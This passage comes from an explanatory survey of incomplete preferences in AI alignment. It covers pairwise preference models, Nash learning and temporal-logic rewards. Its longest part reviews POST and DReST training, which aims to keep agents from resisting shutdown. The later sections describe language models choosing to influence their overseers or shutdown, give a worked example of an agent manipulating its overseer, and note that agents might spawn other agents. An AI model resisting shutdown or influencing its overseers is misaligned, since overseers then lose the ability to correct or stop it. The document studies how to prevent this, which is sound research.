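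A mixture can fit the parcel data almost perfectly. In outcomes $a'$ and $a$, the parcel arrives late but intact, an hour sooner in $a'$. In $b$, it arrives on time but dented. Suppose half the choices come from a ranking that puts $b$ far below the other two and half from one that puts $b$ far above them, and both rankings put $a'$ above $a$ by the same margin. The mixture then predicts that $a'$ is chosen over $a$ 90 percent of the time and that each comparison with $b$ splits 50-50. If we keep only what both rankings agree on, we recover the customer's preorder. But the mixture would fit equally well if the choices came from two groups of raters with different complete rankings.

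### Pairwise models and Nash learning

A general preference model takes two answers together and predicts the chance that a person prefers the first, instead of scoring each answer separately. Researchers mostly adopt such models because preferences can form cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent human preferences exactly when they contain no Condorcet cycle, a loop of majority preferences. Under mild assumptions, the chance of such a cycle approaches one exponentially as the number of answers grows.

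That equivalence requires a preference between every pair, so it doesn't cover the parcel customer's preorder, even though that preorder also has no cycle.

Without scores, training needs another definition of the best policy. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes the maximal lottery, a rule from voting theory. It picks a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats head to head. If three answers beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, each gets a third of the probability. Ordinary RLHF would probably settle on one of them because the randomness of training gave it a slightly higher reward.

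Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Rémi Munos and colleagues, is closely related. It trains two policies against each other to give answers that people prefer to the other's, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* instead describes a system that repeatedly replaces its current answer. The chance of moving to a new answer is proportional to that answer's probability under the starting model times $e^U$, where $U$ measures how strongly people prefer the new answer to the current one.

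These methods treat the parcels differently. Suppose the starting model outputs each parcel with probability 1/3, the penalty weight is 1, and $U$ is the log-odds of the raters' choices.

| Method | $a'$ | $b$ | $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward, then RLHF | 53.2% | 29.9% | 16.8% |
| Nash learning | 49.7% | 37.7% | 12.6% |
| Markov chain | 47.8% | 36.2% | 16.0% |

All three favour $a'$ over $b$, although the raters don't. They differ more clearly if we multiply $U$ and the fitted rewards by an ever larger factor, so that the starting model stops mattering. RLHF then always delivers $a'$. Nash learning splits evenly between $a'$ and $b$ and never delivers $a$, the customer's own shortlist. The Markov chain still delivers $a$ an eighth of the time, because it can move from $a'$ to $b$ and then to $a$, which are the two trades of the money pump.

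Nash learning rules out $a$ because a policy that sometimes delivered $a$ would lose to one that delivered $a'$ in its place, since $a'$ does as well as $a$ against $b$ and better against both $a$ and $a'$. The same argument works for any preorder in which incomparable pairs split evenly and all strict preferences are equally strong. The result also doesn't depend on how often raters compared each pair, provided every pair has enough answers, because the model can estimate each rate separately. This is an advantage over a Bradley–Terry fit when preferences are incomplete.

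But the model still returns a number for every pair and treats ties and incomparable pairs alike, so a system that uses it can't detect when it should consult the user. Some pairwise methods also fall back on a single ranking with more than two candidates. PairRM, for example, can add up each answer's results against all the others and pick the answer with the highest total.

The practical gains are uncertain. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled training pairs for one with 7 billion. A PairRM-style labeller did no better than a Bradley–Terry one, though both led to better results than human labels. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* shows that when preferences depart only slightly from a single score, the first step of both its own method and a standard Nash algorithm approximately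 reproduces RLHF, and the main correction comes in the second step. Xing found only a small misfit in the Chatbot Arena votes, so we shouldn't expect a large correction there.

### From agent runs to events

Scoring a whole sequence lets a reward depend on the order of events, and this approach extends beyond chatbot answers. Gao and colleagues point out that their method, which treats a complete response as one choice, works for any sequence of actions in a deterministic environment.

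When an agent works over many turns, it is harder to tell which turns deserve credit for the outcome, so some methods add rewards along the way. *ProCredit* (2026) combines a score for the whole run with credit for each turn and examines how discounting affects both. A turn that changes nothing still delays every later reward and so lowers the value of those rewards, as when the bee robot waits for a bird. In the paper's experiments, discounting shortened runs on tasks of every difficulty, though nobody may have intended to favor shorter runs.

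A temporal goal needs events instead of turns. Suppose a user wants an agent never to delete files before getting confirmation. If $x$ stands for a deletion and $c$ for a confirmation, the condition in LTLf is

$$(\neg x \mathbin{U} c) \lor \Box \neg x.$$

The agent's log records the deletion as a tool call, so a program can detect it easily. But another language model would probably have to judge whether the user's "sure, go ahead, but keep the photos" counts as confirmation. If that model read each turn correctly 98 percent of the time, with independent errors, about 36 percent of 50-turn runs would produce a fully correct trace. One missed confirmation can leave an automaton in the wrong state for the rest of the run.

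Researchers have already used temporal logic to train language models on a smaller scale. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023), Yunhao Yang and colleagues asked a model for step-by-step driving instructions, converted its answers into automata, and checked these against written rules. They then trained the model to prefer answers that satisfied more rules, and the share of satisfied rules rose from 60 to 90 percent. But counting satisfied rules ranks every pair of answers, so an answer that satisfies only the first rule ties with one that satisfies only the second, even if the user can't rank the two.

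Rahmani and Fu's preference automata would keep such answers incomparable, but nobody appears to have trained a language-model agent on one.

### Agents with no preference between short and long runs

One line of research trains agents to behave as if some trajectories were incomparable, with the aim of stopping advanced agents from resisting shutdown. An agent that prefers longer trajectories because it can achieve more in the extra time has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). Such an agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

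The parcel preferences $a' \succ a$ and $b' \succ b$ form the same pattern of two separate chains, which neither a single score nor an interval for each trajectory can represent. Several theorems suggest that agents will often have incentives to cause or prevent their own shutdown, but these theorems assume complete preferences.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) define preference by behaviour in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. An agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ if it always chooses $X$ over $Y$, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. They test the idea in a grid where an agent collects coins. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 on the short run and 3 on the long one.

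The agent plays the same grid many times in a row without being able to tell one round from another. In round $i$ of the series, it earns

$$\lambda^{\,n-\frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

for collecting a coin of value $c$. Here $m$ is the most it could have collected in a run of the chosen length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, $n$ is how often it has already chosen this length in the series, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The researchers call this DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories".

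With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, the multiplier is 1 in the first round. In the second, it is about 0.95 for repeating the first round's length and 1.05 for switching. After ten short runs, it is 0.59 for another short run and 1.69 for a long one. The agent would gain most by alternating, but it can't remember its previous choices, so the best it can do is choose each length half the time. Dividing by $m$ keeps the bigger coin in the longer run from making the agent favor that length. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of more than one round, an optimal policy chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible on each.

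They measure these two properties separately. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice between lengths. It is 1 if the agent chooses two lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. *Usefulness* is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiments to neural networks, tested on 200 unseen grids, and to a small language model choosing from written options. A later LessWrong forum post about the project, with the same title, added two larger language models and everyday tasks that differ from those in training.

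| Agent | Neutrality, ordinary | Neutrality, DReST | Usefulness, ordinary | Usefulness, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple table-based learner | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Neural network, PPO algorithm | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Neural network, A2C algorithm | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

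"Ordinary" means training on plain coin values in the first four rows and the model before DReST training in the last two. The neural networks collected a larger share of the coins on unseen grids after DReST training. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept them from overfitting to the training grids.

### Does a coin toss amount to incomparability?

An agent that is indifferent between its best short run and its best long run might also choose at random. Llama-3.2-3B's test prompts help to rule out indifference. The short run's coin was worth between 30 and 50, and the long run's was worth more, up to 55. If the model were indifferent between 30 on the short run and 31 on the long run, it should reliably choose 55 on the long run over 30 on the short run. Its neutrality averaged 0.97 over 1,000 prompts, so it can rarely have shown that pattern. The behaviour therefore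 passes a version of the small-improvement test.

This doesn't contradict the proof that a single score can't express incomparability. The number DReST gives a run depends on which lengths the agent chose in earlier rounds, so it isn't a score for the trajectory alone. Over a whole series, the agent still maximises one total, which is higher when it varies its choices. The agent could therefore be described as hedging, as some subjects in the urn experiments may have been. Thornley and colleagues don't need to settle whether it is, because they define a lack of preference simply as choosing at random.

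The method also can't discover whose preferences are incomplete, or where, because the developers decide in advance that runs of different lengths are incomparable. They could in principle count Bob's goals instead of run lengths and teach a robot to alternate between $p_2$ and $p_3$, but Bob might want the robot to ask him rather than choose at random.

### Do the agents stop resisting shutdown?

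Choosing at random between lengths isn't enough to make an agent safe, since it could also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley's answer is a proof that, when the length of the run is uncertain, POST and other conditions together imply that an agent won't give anything up to make one length more likely than another. One of these conditions is that an agent with no preference between two prospects dislikes giving anything up to shift probability from one to the other, just as someone content to decide by tossing a coin would be foolish to pay to bias it.

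Suppose an agent faces an even chance of early shutdown. It will score 10 if that happens and 30 if it doesn't, for an average of 20. By influencing its overseer, it can cut the chance of early shutdown to 10 percent, but the effort lowers the scores to 9 and 28. The average rises to 26.1, so an agent that maximises its average score would interfere. A neutral agent compares the scores separately for each run length, finds that interfering lowers both, and leaves the overseer alone.

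These prompts differ from the training prompts, in which every option had a definite length. The LessWrong account reports that DReST training reduced the average probability of influencing shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59 percent to about 1 percent for Qwen and from 53 percent to 0 for Llama. In an earlier test with Llama-3.2-3B, the rate of influencing a human overseer fell from 91 to 47 percent, but that could simply mean the model had become more random. The newer results are better evidence because both models ended well below one half.

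In some control prompts, influencing shutdown raised the score for both lengths, so a neutral agent should have done it. Qwen favoured it, but Llama was reluctant. Llama may therefore have learned partly to avoid anything that affects shutdown, which is a simpler rule than the one the theory predicts. A 23 or 30 percent probability of interference would still be far too high for an agent that could do serious damage.

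*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that neutrality can make an agent give up a lot of value. If a longer run offers 100 coins and a shorter one offers 1, a neutral agent that chooses between them with equal probability averages 50.5 coins when it could have had 100, and this gap has no upper limit. The paper compares the agent to someone who doesn't pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would be better off keeping the money. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

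Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss. They measure performance within each run length because an agent that always chose the longer run would have the preference they want to remove. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, since they act like agents that are certain they can't affect when they will be shut down. Nobody has yet tested that claim on realistic tasks.

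Another gap is that POST alone doesn't prevent agents from creating other agents, as a member of the project concedes in the discussion on LessWrong. An agent would create them if doing so looked good enough for every possible run length. The reply is that exact copies would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing.

### Asking the user, and scoring silence

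An assistant that can recognize incomparable options still needs a rule for when to involve the user. Drago and colleagues' model could supply one because it gives a probability for each of the four labels. The assistant could show the user both options whenever "incomparable" is the most likely label. The developer would have to set the threshold for asking carefully, because a low one would interrupt users too often. None of the training methods above includes such a rule.

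Standard benchmarks also give developers little reason to let a model call two outcomes incomparable. Suppose people rank 60 of 100 pairs and find the other 40 incomparable, but a benchmark records forced choices that split evenly on those 40. A model that gets the 60 right and guesses on the rest scores about 80. If it declines to rank the rest instead, it scores 60 when the benchmark counts declining as an error, and 80 when declining gets half credit. Declining correctly therefore scores no higher than guessing. To reward it, the benchmark must mark the 40 pairs as incomparable and give full credit for declining to rank them. It must also count declining on the other 60 as an error, or a model could do well by never ranking anything.

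*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a related problem, whether language models recognize when they can't infer a preference from what they've been told. Suppose a person ranks four items from first to fourth. The ranking doesn't determine whether they would rather have the first and fourth together or the second and third, so the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Language models tended to choose a bundle anyway, often the one with the highest-ranked item. The paper distinguishes models that stated this rule as an assumption from models that applied it without saying so, which matters because users can correct an assumption only if they can see it.

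The wording of the question also made a large difference. When models had to list a person's top items and the cut-off fell inside a tie, GPT kept the tied items together 60 percent of the time and Gemini never did. When the question named a particular item, every model kept the tie at least 90 percent of the time. These tests give the model the person's preferences in writing, so they measure whether it can recognise a gap in a ranking, not whether it can learn where a person's gaps are from comparisons.
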